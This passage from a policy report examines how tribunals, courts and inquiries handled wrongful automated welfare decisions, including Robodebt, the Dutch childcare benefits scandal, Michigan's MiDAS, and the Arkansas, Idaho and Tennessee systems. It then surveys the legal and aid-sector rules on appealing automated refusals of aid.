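Universal benefits would not end wrongful exclusion. Haryana's database marked living pensioners as dead, and a pension for everyone over a certain age would have excluded them too if it had relied on the same records. Such errors are easier to appeal because pensioners only have to prove they are alive. The package proposed for Jordan would also pay nothing to a healthy, childless 40-year-old who has lost a job, and South Africa created its grant for people in that position.

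## When the agency does not correct itself: tribunals, courts and inquiries

If appeals can't fix a fault and the agency won't look for it, people have to turn to judges, public inquiries and the press. Most of the best-documented cases involve people who were already receiving a benefit when the government accused them of fraud, billed them for old payments or cut them off. These cases rarely involve families that a poverty score excluded from the start.

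Someone who gets a demand for $3,000 knows that something has happened, and may have old payslips that prove the government wrong. If she wins, a judge can order a refund of a known sum. A family left off an aid list usually has none of these advantages. The faults in the two kinds of case are more alike, because a bad formula or line of code treats thousands of people the same way whether the software is choosing recipients or looking for fraud. In all six cases below, the rule or formula that did the damage was set in advance, though the Dutch authorities also used a trained model to choose whom to check.

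### 431 decisions that didn't stop Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, looked for welfare recipients who had earned more than they declared. Benefits there depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office's records gave one total for a longer period, often a year. The software divided that total evenly over the fortnights and treated the result as the person's income for each one.

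Suppose a student earns A$26,000 between July and December, then stops working and claims a student payment from January to June. Her employer keeps her listed as an employee all year. She correctly declares no income while she is on the payment, but the software spreads her earnings evenly over the year's 26 fortnights, at A$1,000 each, and calculates that she failed to declare A$13,000.

Before Robodebt, staff who saw such a mismatch could ask the employer for the fortnightly figures. Under the scheme, the student had to disprove the debt herself, if necessary with payslips from years before. Two lawyers at Victoria Legal Aid, Browne and Brumby-Rendell (2020), report in *An in-depth look at our robo-debt test case* that this let the agency raise about 20,000 potential debts a week, up from 20,000 a year. When people didn't respond, the agency often added a 10% penalty, sent debt collectors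 or took their tax refunds. Only 1.1% of the debts got a statutory internal review, and the reviewers often repeated the averaging used to calculate the debt.

People could then go to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, whose members were independent of the agency and decided each case afresh. *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*, a speech by the tribunal's president (Kyrou, 2024), cites the Royal Commission's count of 431 decisions between 2016 and 2022 in which members questioned averaging. They accepted it in about 114 others, so members doubted the method in about four of every five decisions where they considered it.

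Each decision settled only one person's debt. First-level hearings were private and the tribunal didn't publish the results, so nobody else with the same kind of debt could cite them. The department could have appealed to a second level, where decisions are usually public, but it never did. In March 2017 a tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled that averaging couldn't legally establish a debt. The department's lawyers found no grounds to challenge his ruling, but the department kept averaging, on the basis that some other members accepted it. In May 2018 its lawyers advised against challenging another decision because a challenge would put the method "squarely into the public arena".

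Losing these cases quietly cost the government little. It unlawfully asserted at least A$1.763 billion in debts against about 433,000 people, or about A$4,070 each, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021). If the debts in the 431 decisions were of average size, giving them all up would have cost about A$1.8 million, or 0.1% of the total.

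The agency also had no effective way to notice the pattern. *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (The New Daily, 2023) reports that the manager of the agency's appeals branch told the later inquiry she had never read Carney's ruling. She said her branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made in a year, though that is about 33 decisions per person. According to Kyrou, the department's secretary was legally required to consider tribunal decisions but did not hear about the adverse ones.

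A test case in the Federal Court finally stopped the averaging. Victoria Legal Aid's first client, Madeleine Masterton, had a debt of A$3,725. Within a week of her filing, the agency cut it to A$603. It then recalculated without averaging and found that she owed nothing, and the government argued that the court had nothing left to decide. Legal Aid filed a second case for Deanna Amato, who had learned of her A$3,215 debt when the government took her tax refund. Averaging had overstated her income almost fourfold for the weeks when she was a student. The agency got her payslips only after she sued, and they showed an overpayment of A$1.48. In November 2019, two weeks before the hearing was due, the agency told staff to stop raising debts on averages alone, and the government then conceded the case.

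### What Robodebt's victims got back

The government promised to refund the roughly A$751 million it had collected from 381,000 people. A class action brought another A$112 million. After A$8.4 million in legal costs, that left about A$260 for each of the 394,000 eligible people. The judge who approved the settlement in 2021 saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful.

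The Royal Commission, a public inquiry that could compel witnesses and documents, then produced that kind of evidence. The department's own lawyers had advised in December 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging was inconsistent with the law. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) explains that the claimants went back to court, arguing that the first settlement was unfair given evidence they hadn't had. On 23 June 2026 the court approved a further A$475 million, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*.

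People had to register for a share, and about 125,000 did, according to the Australian broadcaster SBS. That is fewer than three in ten of the 433,000 people with unlawful debts. The parties had proposed fixed payments of A$750 to A$1,750 for most people who had paid such a debt, and individual assessment for those claiming larger losses. The law firm running the scheme expects to start paying the individually assessed claims in mid-2028, thirteen years after Robodebt began.

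Australia replaced the tribunal in October 2024. The new one must publish decisions that involve significant points of law, as the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended, and its president must report systemic problems to ministers. The tribunal can compel an agency to attend a hearing, and its president can send an important question to a senior panel, whose rulings most other members must take into account. Kyrou thinks a tribunal with these powers would have acted on Robodebt by March 2017, 32 months before the averaging stopped. He concedes that a department could still avoid a ruling by offering to settle.

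### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Australian tribunal members mostly recognised the error in the cases they heard, but in the Netherlands the highest court for benefit disputes upheld the rule that caused the harm.

The Dutch government paid working parents part of their childcare costs in advance and later checked that they had paid their own share. Parents who couldn't prove they had paid all of it lost the whole year's benefit. Suppose childcare cost €10,000, the benefit covered €8,000, and the parents could prove paying €1,500 of their €2,000 share. They would have had to repay all €8,000. Under a proportional rule, the benefit would have been 80% of the €9,500 they could account for, or €7,600, and they would have owed €400.

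The benefits office used a trained model to pick applications for staff to check. The model treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk, which helps explain who came under scrutiny. The size of the debts came from the all-or-nothing rule, which officials applied to anyone whose papers were incomplete.

Parents could take their cases to independent judges, and many did. But the Raad van State (Council of State), whose rulings lower courts generally follow, held to the all-or-nothing rule from 2011 until October 2019, according to Advocatie's *Raad van State biedt excuses aan voor te strenge lijn in toeslagenaffaire*. Because the judges read the law the way the agency did, a parent with a lawyer, a hearing and a sympathetic story could still lose. In some cases the benefits office also kept relevant documents from the parents and the court.

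Outside the courts, the national ombudsman criticised the benefits office in 2017, and journalists and a few members of parliament pursued the story from 2018. In October 2019 the court ruled that the office had to act proportionately when it set and reclaimed the benefit, according to *De ontwikkeling van het evenredigheidsbeginsel in Nederland sinds de toeslagenaffaire* by Aarrass, Eleveld and colleagues. The judges did this by reinterpreting the existing law. After reviewing their own record, they concluded that they could and should have changed course earlier, according to a letter published by the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament.

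The state secretary for finance apologised in March 2020. The Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2020) lists biased fraud-hunting, a lack of human judgment, the harsh rule, and political pressure to fight fraud among the causes. A parliamentary inquiry reported in December 2020, and the government resigned the next month.

Victims receive at least €30,000, and more if they can show larger losses. Nearly 70,000 people had applied by the deadline at the end of 2023, and by 2025 the government had accepted more than 40,000 of them as victims. Working out each family's actual losses has taken far longer than paying the flat sum. When the government proposed in 2023 to extend compensation to more groups, the advisory arm of the Raad van State questioned whether it could do so without further delays. In 2025 the government was aiming to finish most of the work by the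 end of 2027, eight years after the court changed its position.

### Michigan's automated fraud findings

In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency began using software called MiDAS to look for fraud. It compared claims with employers' records and sometimes spread a worker's pay evenly over a quarter, much as Robodebt spread it over a year. When the figures differed, the software sent a questionnaire asking whether the person had intentionally given false information. Many questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped checking once they found work. If the person didn't answer within ten days, the software could record fraud without an official seeing the case. The person then owed the benefit plus a penalty of four times as much, so a disputed $1,000 became a debt of $5,000.

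People had 30 days to appeal, but many first heard of the finding long after that, when the state seized their wages or tax refund. Few of them had an open appeal, so the people who decided appeals had little chance of noticing the fault.

Several claimants and a trade union sued in federal court in April 2015, and the agency stopped making fully automatic fraud findings later that year. When it rechecked the old cases, it found that about 85% of the roughly 40,000 findings made by software alone were wrong. Staff had taken some part in roughly 22,600 other findings, and 44% of those were also wrong. The two groups may have differed in other ways, but some human involvement did not make the findings reliable.

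The state refunded about $21 million. In a separate case, *Bauserman*, accused workers sought damages, and the state argued that they had sued too late. In 2019 Michigan's Supreme Court held that the time limit ran from the day the state took a person's money, which saved the claims of people who had never seen a notice. In 2022 the state agreed to pay $20 million, and a judge gave final approval in 2024.

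### Care budgets in Arkansas and Idaho

Two American cases about care for disabled people are closer to aid selection, because in both a formula used answers to a questionnaire to set the amount of help. Medicaid, the public health programme for people with low incomes, pays for care at home. In Arkansas, nurses used to decide how many hours each person needed. In January 2016 the state replaced their judgement with an algorithm that sorted people into tiers, each with a fixed number of hours. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, went from 56 hours of care a week to 32.

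Dobbs could appeal, but nobody at the state could explain to people like her why they had lost hours. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) describes one person who asked the state to turn the algorithm off and return to assessments by people. A hearing officer could have corrected a wrong answer on the questionnaire, but the answers were often right.

The lawsuit, known as *Ledgerwood*, gave Legal Aid of Arkansas access to the calculations. Its lawyers found that the software didn't count cerebral palsy properly and mishandled diabetes. These coding faults affected hundreds of people, and officials hadn't known about them. The judge struck down the method in May 2018 because the state had failed to give the public proper notice of the new rule and a chance to comment, not because of the coding faults. The state dropped the algorithm by the start of 2019 and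 adopted a different standard assessment, which also sorts people into tiers. The ruling didn't compensate anyone for the care they had missed.

Idaho's formula worked much like a proxy means test. Statisticians had used past spending to estimate the cost of care for an adult with a developmental disability, based on answers to an assessment. That estimate set the person's annual budget. When some budgets fell sharply in 2011, the state refused to disclose the formula, calling it a trade secret, so people who appealed had to argue that their budgets were too low without knowing how they had been calculated.

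The American Civil Liberties Union's Idaho branch sued in 2012, in *K.W. v. Armstrong*, and the court ordered the state to disclose the formula. The state had thrown out about two-thirds of its historical records because of gaps and errors, and had built the formula on the rest. In March 2016 the judge ruled that the formula was too unreliable to satisfy the constitutional right to a fair procedure. The claimants didn't receive a large payout, but a court order protected their budgets from cuts while the case ran, and the settlement required the state to develop a new formula. *K.W.* is the most encouraging of these cases for families refused by a poverty score, because the judge examined how the state had built the formula as well as how it had informed people.

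### Tennessee's Medicaid software

Tennessee launched new software in 2019 to decide who qualified for Medicaid. It applied fixed eligibility rules, but it sometimes used wrong data or put people in the wrong household. It also failed to check every category under which someone might qualify, so a disabled woman who no longer qualified in one category could lose her health insurance even though she qualified in another.

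Here too, appeals did little to correct the software's faults. The state could refuse a hearing when it thought an appeal raised no factual dispute. A person who lost coverage because the software skipped a category may have no fact to dispute, since every entry in the file can be correct. Some people also waited longer than the 90 days the law allowed.

In March 2020 a group of enrolees brought a class action, *A.M.C. v. Smith*. The state restored coverage to people who had sued and argued that their claims were over, but the case continued because it covered everyone who had lost coverage. In August 2024 the judge ruled that the state had broken federal Medicaid law, disability law and the constitutional guarantee of a fair procedure. He wrote that getting care shouldn't take "luck, perseverance, and zealous lawyering". The ruling established that the state was liable but left the remedy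 to be decided.

### Does seeing the evidence win the case?

In most of these cases, the challenge advanced once outsiders could see the data or the calculation. Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, looked for this pattern in 168 challenges to algorithmic decisions from 2012 to 2025. Stewart drew them from about 800 search results in two legal databases, regulators' published enforcement actions, academic surveys, journalism and campaigners' lists. Thirty concern government programmes, including all the cases above except Tennessee's. Stewart counted a challenge as successful if it led to a settlement of at least $50,000, or to a judgment, injunction or official finding against the organisation.

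| What the challengers could see | Succeeded | Failed | Unfinished | Success rate in finished cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs, outputs and the logic or comparable cases | 45 | 6 | 1 | 88% |
| Outputs or patterns only | 56 | 2 | 30 | 97% |
| Nothing beyond the decision | 1 | 10 | 17 | 9% |

The six failures in the top row were all suits against online platforms, which have special legal protection in the United States. Across the top two rows, 93% of challengers with some evidence succeeded. The quality of the explanation they had received made no visible difference, as 94% succeeded after a detailed explanation and 94% after none. All four challengers who got a detailed explanation but no access to evidence lost.

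The 93% almost certainly overstates a typical claimant's chances. Regulators mostly publish the actions they win, and journalists and campaigners remember famous victories. Suppose that challengers who see the evidence win 50 cases out of 100. If every win ends up in a newspaper or database but only one loss in ten does, a researcher will find 50 wins and 5 losses, a success rate of 91%. Johnson and colleagues instead collected 40 campaigns to get rid of an algorithm and found that 24 (60%) had succeeded. They chose campaigns with plenty of public documentation, so even that rate may be too high. Jordan's Takaful formula was among the 16 systems still in use.

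Over-counting famous wins can't by itself explain the gap between the rows, since it would also inflate the success rate of people without evidence. Stewart suggests several other explanations, including that judges may grant access more readily in strong cases. The coding may also have widened the gap, because in borderline cases Stewart recorded partial access if challengers could make specific, testable claims and no access if their claims stayed general. Someone with an unfounded complaint will struggle to be specific however much they are allowed to see.

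One researcher did all the coding, and the paper is inconsistent in places. The text names three cases that failed despite access, but the appendix lists all three as having no access. By the appendix's count, one of 14 cases without access succeeded, rather than one of 11, so this error doesn't weaken the finding.

How the cases are counted is a bigger problem for anyone interested in appeals. Robodebt appears as one success with full access to evidence, although much of that evidence came out at an inquiry after the scheme had ended. The Dutch scandal also counts as one success, and the parents who lost in court for eight years don't appear separately. Stewart acknowledges that the sample may miss administrative appeals, which are the only kind of challenge most refused families will make.

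Stewart sees the results as a reason to let people test a decision without suing, by submitting up to 50 altered versions of their own case and seeing whether the answer changes. Huang and Grote propose a similar approach.

### What a court can reach

| System | In use from | Stopped or ruled unlawful | Roughly how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | 2015 | November 2019 | 4 years |
| Dutch all-or-nothing rule, as upheld by the court | 2011 | October 2019 | 8 years |
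| MiDAS's fully automatic findings | October 2013 | 2015 | 2 years |
| Arkansas care hours | January 2016 | 2018 | 2–3 years |
| Idaho care budgets | 2011 | March 2016 | 5 years |
| Tennessee Medicaid software | 2019 | August 2024 | 5 years |

The rural phase of Novissi paid its recipients for five months. Even the quickest of these challenges would have ended long after such a programme had spent its money, so courts reviewing emergency aid can do little more than award compensation or improve the next programme.

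In a permanent programme, a court can order the agency to correct an error for everyone it affected, including people who never appealed. Suppose that in the invented district a coding fault causes 3,000 of the 15,000 wrongful exclusions. At the earlier catch rate of 7.2%, appeals would correct 216 of them. If a judge ordered the agency to fix the code and score everyone again, all 3,000 would qualify, and the district's overall catch rate would rise to about 26%. A court can do the same for an unlawful rule, such as Robodebt's averaging or, if Judge Twala's ruling survives the state's appeal, South Africa's ban on new evidence.

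The other 12,000 families would be no better off. Some have an error in their own records, and the formula rates others as richer than they are, each for a different reason. A judge can't examine 12,000 households, and may uphold a formula that misjudges many of them if the state built it carefully and adopted it properly. Courts mostly review whether an agency acted lawfully, not whether it found the poorest people. Arkansas lost because of how it had introduced its algorithm, and the ruling left it free to introduce another. In 2020 a Dutch court stopped SyRI, a system for profiling possible benefit fraudsters, on privacy grounds.

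Agencies can also buy off the strongest claimants, as Australia and Tennessee tried to do, while other people remain wrongly refused. A class action makes this much harder, but it needs lawyers willing to work for years without pay or a charity willing to fund them. The judge who approved the first Robodebt settlement doubted that anyone would have brought the case if the law firm hadn't taken on the financial risk.

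A court can also order payments only to people someone can identify. Australia's government had a record of every debt it had raised, so it could refund people who had never complained. A judge could have ordered a recheck of the roughly 381,000 people who registered for rural Novissi and received nothing, but nobody has a list of those who tried to register on a borrowed phone and gave up.

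## What the law and aid standards require

Whether a family has a legal right to appeal a refusal of aid depends on who made the decision, in which country, and sometimes on whether a clerk approved it. The oldest right to appeal comes from social security treaties written before welfare offices used computers. Data protection law and newer rules on AI restrict automated decisions, and aid organisations follow standards that they mostly set for themselves.

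### The right to appeal a refusal

The *Social Security (Minimum Standards) Convention, 1952*, usually called Convention 102, gives every claimant a right of appeal when an agency refuses a benefit or pays the wrong amount. The ILO, the UN's labour agency, adopted the Convention and still classes it as up to date. The Convention doesn't specify how people should appeal, but according to *Role of international social security standards*, the ILO currently interprets it as requiring someone independent of the original decision-maker to decide the appeal. An agency that only reviews its own refusals would not meet this requirement.

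The Convention binds only countries that have ratified it. Togo ratified it in 2013 and Jordan in 2014, but South Africa has not. The Convention covers nine kinds of benefit, including old-age pensions, unemployment benefit and family benefit, and a country can ratify it by accepting as few as three. An emergency payment to informal workers doesn't clearly belong to any of the nine. Only a "claimant" has the right to appeal, which leaves out a family that was scored in a house-to-house survey and never contacted again.

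The ILO's Recommendation 202, adopted in 2012, suits aid programmes better because it concerns basic income security for people who can't earn enough. It calls for appeal procedures that are impartial, simple, rapid and free for the applicant. ILO recommendations are not binding, even on governments that voted for them.

The UN's regional commission for Asia and the Pacific (ESCAP) recommends three channels for complaints in *Establish appeals and complaints mechanisms that support accountability*. The payment provider should deal with lost cards and faulty tokens, the programme's administrators should take complaints about its processes, and an independent body such as an ombudsman should act as a last resort. The people who handle appeals should not also run the scheme, so the administrators would need a separate appeals team. ESCAP also notes that appeals against exclusion are harder to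 handle under a proxy means test than under clear criteria.

### Automated decisions under EU law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied to public bodies and companies since 2018. Under Article 15, people can ask an organisation for a copy of their data and, if it makes automated decisions about them, for meaningful information about the logic involved. The organisation normally has a month to reply. Article 22 bars decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects, unless the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent.

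Where Article 22 of the GDPR allows automated decisions because of a contract or consent, it guarantees human intervention, a chance to express one's point of view and a right to contest the decision. A benefits agency would usually rely instead on a law that authorises its decisions, and Article 22 then requires only that the law include "suitable measures" to protect people. The GDPR's preamble lists the right to challenge a decision among those measures, but a preamble is not binding by itself. A government can therefore decide many details of how people contest its benefit decisions.

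Two rulings of the EU's Court of Justice have strengthened these rights. The SCHUFA case, decided in December 2023, concerned a German company that calculates credit scores. SCHUFA argued that it made no decisions, since the bank decided whether to lend. The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the bank couldn't explain the score, and SCHUFA, which could, would have no duty to.

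The other case, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, began when a mobile phone operator refused a woman a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit check. In February 2025 the court ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Giving her a complicated formula wouldn't be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might be. If the company claimed that its method was a trade secret, it had to show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which would weigh her right to an explanation against the company's interest in secrecy. Under that rule, an agency couldn't withhold a formula simply by calling it confidential, as Idaho's agency did.

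Freiesleben and colleagues read the GDPR even more broadly. They argue that the right to express a point of view should let people submit facts the model did not use, and that the duty to correct inaccurate data supports showing people their own entries. No court has yet confirmed these interpretations, and the researchers cite legal scholars who find the right to contest "barely articulated" in the regulation.

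### The pending changes to the GDPR

The European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR in November 2025. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, objected that they would turn Article 22 from a prohibition with exceptions into a permission with conditions. The change could matter in court, because an agency that departs from a prohibition has to justify doing so. EU governments resisted the change, and EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed its removal from their compromise text. A later draft from the Council of the EU (May 2026) again gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions.

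The May draft would still make it easier to automate decisions about contracts, by stating that a company may do so even if a human could have made them. That would have little effect on benefits agencies, which rarely rely on the contract exception.

A less noticed Commission proposal would let organisations refuse an access request, or charge for it, if the person was abusing the right for purposes other than protecting their data. A family that asks for its file to fight a refusal of aid could be accused of this. The Council's May draft narrowed the ground to cases where the organisation can demonstrate an abusive intention, which would be much harder to use against such a family.

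The proposed changes to Article 22 are not law. EU governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*), but talks can't start until the European Parliament has a position too, which Rudl (2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*) expects in February. Until the governments and Parliament agree, the present Article 22 applies.

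### The AI Act and its postponed duties

The EU's AI Act of 2024 classes AI systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits as "high-risk". The authority will have to tell people that it is using such a system and assign staff with the necessary competence and authority to oversee it. Public bodies must also assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before they start using it. Under Article 86, a person harmed by a decision can ask for a clear explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, this applies even when an official made the final decision.

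These duties were due to begin in August 2026. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* (2026) reports that in May the governments confirmed a deal to amend the Act. The amendment took effect in July and postponed the high-risk duties for benefit systems until 2 December 2027. Article 86 is outside the postponed chapter, but it depends on the high-risk classification, which is in that chapter, so people probably can't rely on it before then either.

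The Act also may not cover the kinds of system that make most aid decisions. Its definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules written by people, such as a check for a car in a government database. Commission guidelines from 2025 suggest that some uses of ordinary linear regression fall outside the definition too, which could exempt a proxy means test. A model that uses phone data would be covered. A family excluded because of a wrong database entry would have to rely on the GDPR, which doesn't distinguish between AI and rule-based software.

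### The SyRI ruling

A court can also test an automated system against human rights treaties. SyRI was a Dutch system that combined records from many agencies to flag people for investigation over possible benefit fraud. *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) describes how agencies sent their data to a central bureau, which replaced names with codes and compared the records with a risk model. The bureau then re-identified the people flagged as suspicious and passed their cases to the ministry. The law allowed 17 broad categories of data. The government kept the model secret, even from the judges, because it feared that fraudsters would learn to avoid detection.

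In February 2020 the district court in The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI breached the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The judges accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but found the law too opaque and its use of data too broad to strike a fair balance between that aim and privacy. They also warned of hidden discrimination, since the state had used SyRI only in poor neighbourhoods. Campaign groups and a trade union brought the case, so it didn't depend on finding someone SyRI had wrongly flagged.

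The judges left open whether SyRI made "solely automated" decisions under the GDPR, although they found that a risk report significantly affected the person concerned. The SyRI law didn't require anyone to tell people that the system had flagged them. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius think the ruling's immediate effects were limited because it rested on the facts of one system. In aid, the ruling is mainly useful for challenging a whole scheme whose operators collect too much data and explain too little. Ending a phone-data scheme on these grounds would protect people's call records but wouldn't enrol anyone in an aid programme.

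### Rules outside the EU

**The United Kingdom** relaxed its version of Article 22 of the GDPR in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, with effect from February 2026. Organisations may now generally make significant decisions by automated means, with tighter limits when they use sensitive data such as health records. They must tell people about the decision and let them make representations, get human intervention and contest the result. These safeguards apply whatever the legal basis for the decision, so on paper a British benefit claimant has a clearer right to contest an automated refusal than a claimant in the EU whose government relies on an authorising law.

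**Canada's** Directive on Automated Decision-Making has bound federal departments since 2020, and the government revised it in 2025. It covers software that assists or replaces an official, including simple rule-based systems. Departments must assess a system's impact before using it, give notice, explain decisions and tell people how to challenge them. A person must make the final decision in the highest-impact cases. The directive is an internal government policy and doesn't bind the provinces, which run most social assistance.

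Under M-25-21, a White House memorandum of April 2025, US federal agencies must treat AI as "high-impact" when it is the main basis for a decision about government benefits, and must offer timely human review and a chance to appeal where appropriate. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, reports that agencies have listed 3,611 uses of AI, 445 of them high-impact. The memorandum doesn't cover systems that follow only human-written rules, and refused applicants can't enforce it in court. The older programme laws are more useful to applicants. For example, anyone refused SNAP can ask for a hearing within 90 days, whether a person or a computer made the decision.

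Colorado passed a wider law in 2024 that covered essential government services and included rights to correct data and appeal to a human. Lawmakers postponed it, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower law that still provides for data correction and human review. The new law takes effect in January 2027.

South Africa's Protection of Personal Information Act restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that builds a profile of, for example, a person's creditworthiness or conduct. A law may authorise such decisions if it protects people's interests, including by letting them make representations. It is debatable whether adding up a month's bank deposits amounts to a profile. The country's administrative justice law applies whether or not there is a profile, and gives people notice, a chance to be heard and, on request, reasons. Judge Twala's ruling against the SRD grant's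 checks rested on the constitution instead.

### Who was bound in Togo, and who is bound in a refugee camp

Few of these rules would have helped a woman whom Novissi excluded. Togo's government paid her neighbours, researchers scored the phone numbers, two phone companies supplied the records and GiveDirectly raised the money. No European or American rule on automated decisions bound the Togolese government. The US memorandum covers federal agencies, not American charities. The GDPR applies to organisations established in the EU wherever the people whose data they process live, so a French or German charity in GiveDirectly's role would have had duties to people in Togo.

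Togo's parliament passed a data protection act in October 2019, but the authority meant to enforce it wasn't yet operating when Novissi began. A 2010 act of ECOWAS, the West African regional bloc, bars decisions with legal effects that rest solely on automated profiling. For the money to be of use, a claimant would have needed a court willing to apply these acts to a new kind of programme within five months.

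UN agencies are harder to challenge in court because a 1946 convention makes the United Nations immune from legal process in national courts unless it waives immunity. UNHCR and WFP have data protection policies that let people see and correct their records, and their joint guidance on appeals sets out how staff should hear a case. If the agencies wrongly reject an appeal, though, a refugee can't ask a local judge to overrule them. She could sue the host government, but it could correctly argue that it didn't make the decision.

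### Standards that fill part of the gap

Since October 2018, governments that borrow from the World Bank for a project have had to set up a grievance mechanism in proportion to the project's risks. Under the Bank's standard, the mechanism "may include" a written log, published response times and a further appeal, possibly to the courts, but these aren't required. People can also complain to the Bank directly. Its Inspection Panel examines claims that the Bank broke its own policies and caused harm, but can't reverse a refusal of aid. For a loan-funded programme such as Jordan's Takaful, the Bank therefore requires a channel for complaints, but not an independent person who can correct an applicant's score.

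The 2024 edition of the Core Humanitarian Standard, which aid organisations adopt voluntarily, sets out nine commitments to people in crises. One is that people can safely report concerns and complaints and get them addressed. Outside auditors can check whether an organisation keeps to the standard. The commitment covers complaints as different as theft, sexual abuse by staff and a missing payment, so an organisation could pass an audit with a good hotline even if the hotline's staff could not reopen an eligibility decision.

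GiveDirectly has gone into more detail about algorithms than most charities. Lummis, Luk and Ramprasad (2024), in *GiveDirectly's approach to responsible AI/ML*, set out principles of transparency, consent, privacy, inclusion and rigour. Before using a model to choose recipients, staff are to consult the community, compare the model with other methods and check whether it wrongly excludes people from some groups more often than others. If they can't correct a bias, they won't use the model.

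The charity has applied some of this. In Malawi it checked the phone-data model and found it no more likely than a proxy means test to wrongly exclude women or particular age groups, although neither method treated all groups equally. In Bangladesh it dropped phone data from the selection because a model based on census answers was more accurate. It also interviewed 50 people in Malawi and Kenya. Many, especially in cities, liked the idea of an instant assessment by phone if it was accurate and brought the money sooner, but some feared that their data would reach neighbours who might harm them.

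These checks are about groups, so a model can treat men and women alike and still wrongly exclude half the poor of both sexes. For individuals, the framework provides a call centre that takes requests about how GiveDirectly uses, stores or deletes their data and, "where feasible", other ways to be assessed. In Malawi and Bangladesh, everyone could choose an in-person survey instead of the phone model, which offers some protection because a surveyor collects evidence the phone records lack. But the framework has no procedure for someone who chose the phone model, was refused and thinks the model was wrong.

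### Testing the rules against three loopholes

An agency that wanted to avoid a duty to hear appeals could add a token official, restrict what the reviewer may do, or not tell people that it had decided anything. The main rules on automated decisions differ in how well they stand up to this:

| Rule | Covers fixed rules as well as trained models? | Covers a decision that an official signs? | Agency must tell people? |
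|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Yes | Only if the official adds little | Yes, with exceptions |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Mostly not | Yes | Yes |
| UK Act of 2025 | Yes | Only without meaningful human involvement | Yes |
| Canada's directive | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | No | Yes, if AI is the main basis | Not of each refusal |
| South Africa's data protection act | Only if they build a profile | No | Only in general terms |

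**Token human review.** Polish job-centre staff changed the profile the computer assigned in fewer than one case in a hundred. If the law covers only "solely automated" decisions, an agency could point to those staff and argue that it doesn't apply. The SCHUFA ruling makes that argument difficult in the EU, since an office that accepts 99% of the scores is drawing strongly on them. European regulators had already advised that human involvement counts only if the person has the authority and competence to change the result. Canada's rules also cover software that only assists officials, so the argument doesn't arise there. An override rate near zero doesn't prove that officials are rubber-stamping, because the software might be right. A regulator would also need to know how long officials spent on each case and what they saw.

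A reviewer can pass the ILO's test of independence and still lack the power or information to correct a decision. South Africa's tribunal members come from outside the agency but can't consider a bank statement. Recommendation 202 calls for effective procedures, and the GDPR and the British act let people put their case, but none of them clearly requires a reviewer to override a formula whose inputs are correct. A reviewer could therefore lawfully refuse the father who is too ill to ride his motorcycle. A stricter rule would give every reviewer the right to accept new evidence and depart from the score, and would require the agency to fund enough reviewers to do it.

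**People who never hear of a decision.** Article 15 helps only people who know there is something to ask about and then ask. The GDPR also requires organisations to disclose automated decision-making without being asked, with exceptions, such as when a law provides for the use of the data. A general privacy notice may meet that duty without telling any particular family that it was refused. The British and Canadian rules come closest to requiring an individual notice.

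It can be hard to say when a decision happens, as in Novissi. The researchers scored about 5.7 million subscribers before anyone registered, and people consented only when they dialled in. By the reasoning in SCHUFA, the score was arguably already the decision for everyone who later registered. It had no effect on poor subscribers who never registered, so a right to notice of every automated decision would have reached the 381,000 registrants who were not paid, but not this larger group.

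### Proposals for going further

Caputo proposes three changes to US administrative law that could also apply to aid formulas. An agency would keep a dossier on each AI system, recording its purpose, test results, monitoring and versions. A material change to the model would count as a change to the rule it applies and require a new public process. Judges would defer more readily to agencies that had audited their systems to a set standard.

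The dossier would have saved the Idaho claimants years of argument over how the state built its formula. The rule on changes would stop an agency from quietly altering the weights, though a programme that recalculates them after every survey would need a quick procedure. Deference to audits is riskier for refused families. A formula can pass an audit because it is as accurate as such formulas get, yet still exclude half of the poor, and a judge who defers to the audit may be less willing to look at one family's case. It would be safer to accept an audit as evidence about the formula but never as an answer to an individual appeal.

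Freiesleben and colleagues go further, arguing that the right to contest could become meaningless if organisations don't support people in using it. They concede that their proposals would be expensive, since an agency would have to train several equally good models, respond to people's evidence and perhaps reveal commercially sensitive methods. But where an organisation can't provide this support, they think it may be questionable whether the decision should be automated at all.

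In an emergency, an agency can avoid much of the delay from appeals by paying first and hearing them afterwards. Requiring a full appeals service first would have delayed Novissi's money for food. Appeals heard afterwards still need staff. If 5% of rural Novissi's 381,000 unpaid registrants had appealed, there would have been about 19,000 cases. At the refugee agencies' upper estimate of five cases a day each, 50 caseworkers would have needed about 76 working days, which fits within the five months of payments. If 23% had appealed, as in Uganda, the same staff would have needed about 350 working days.

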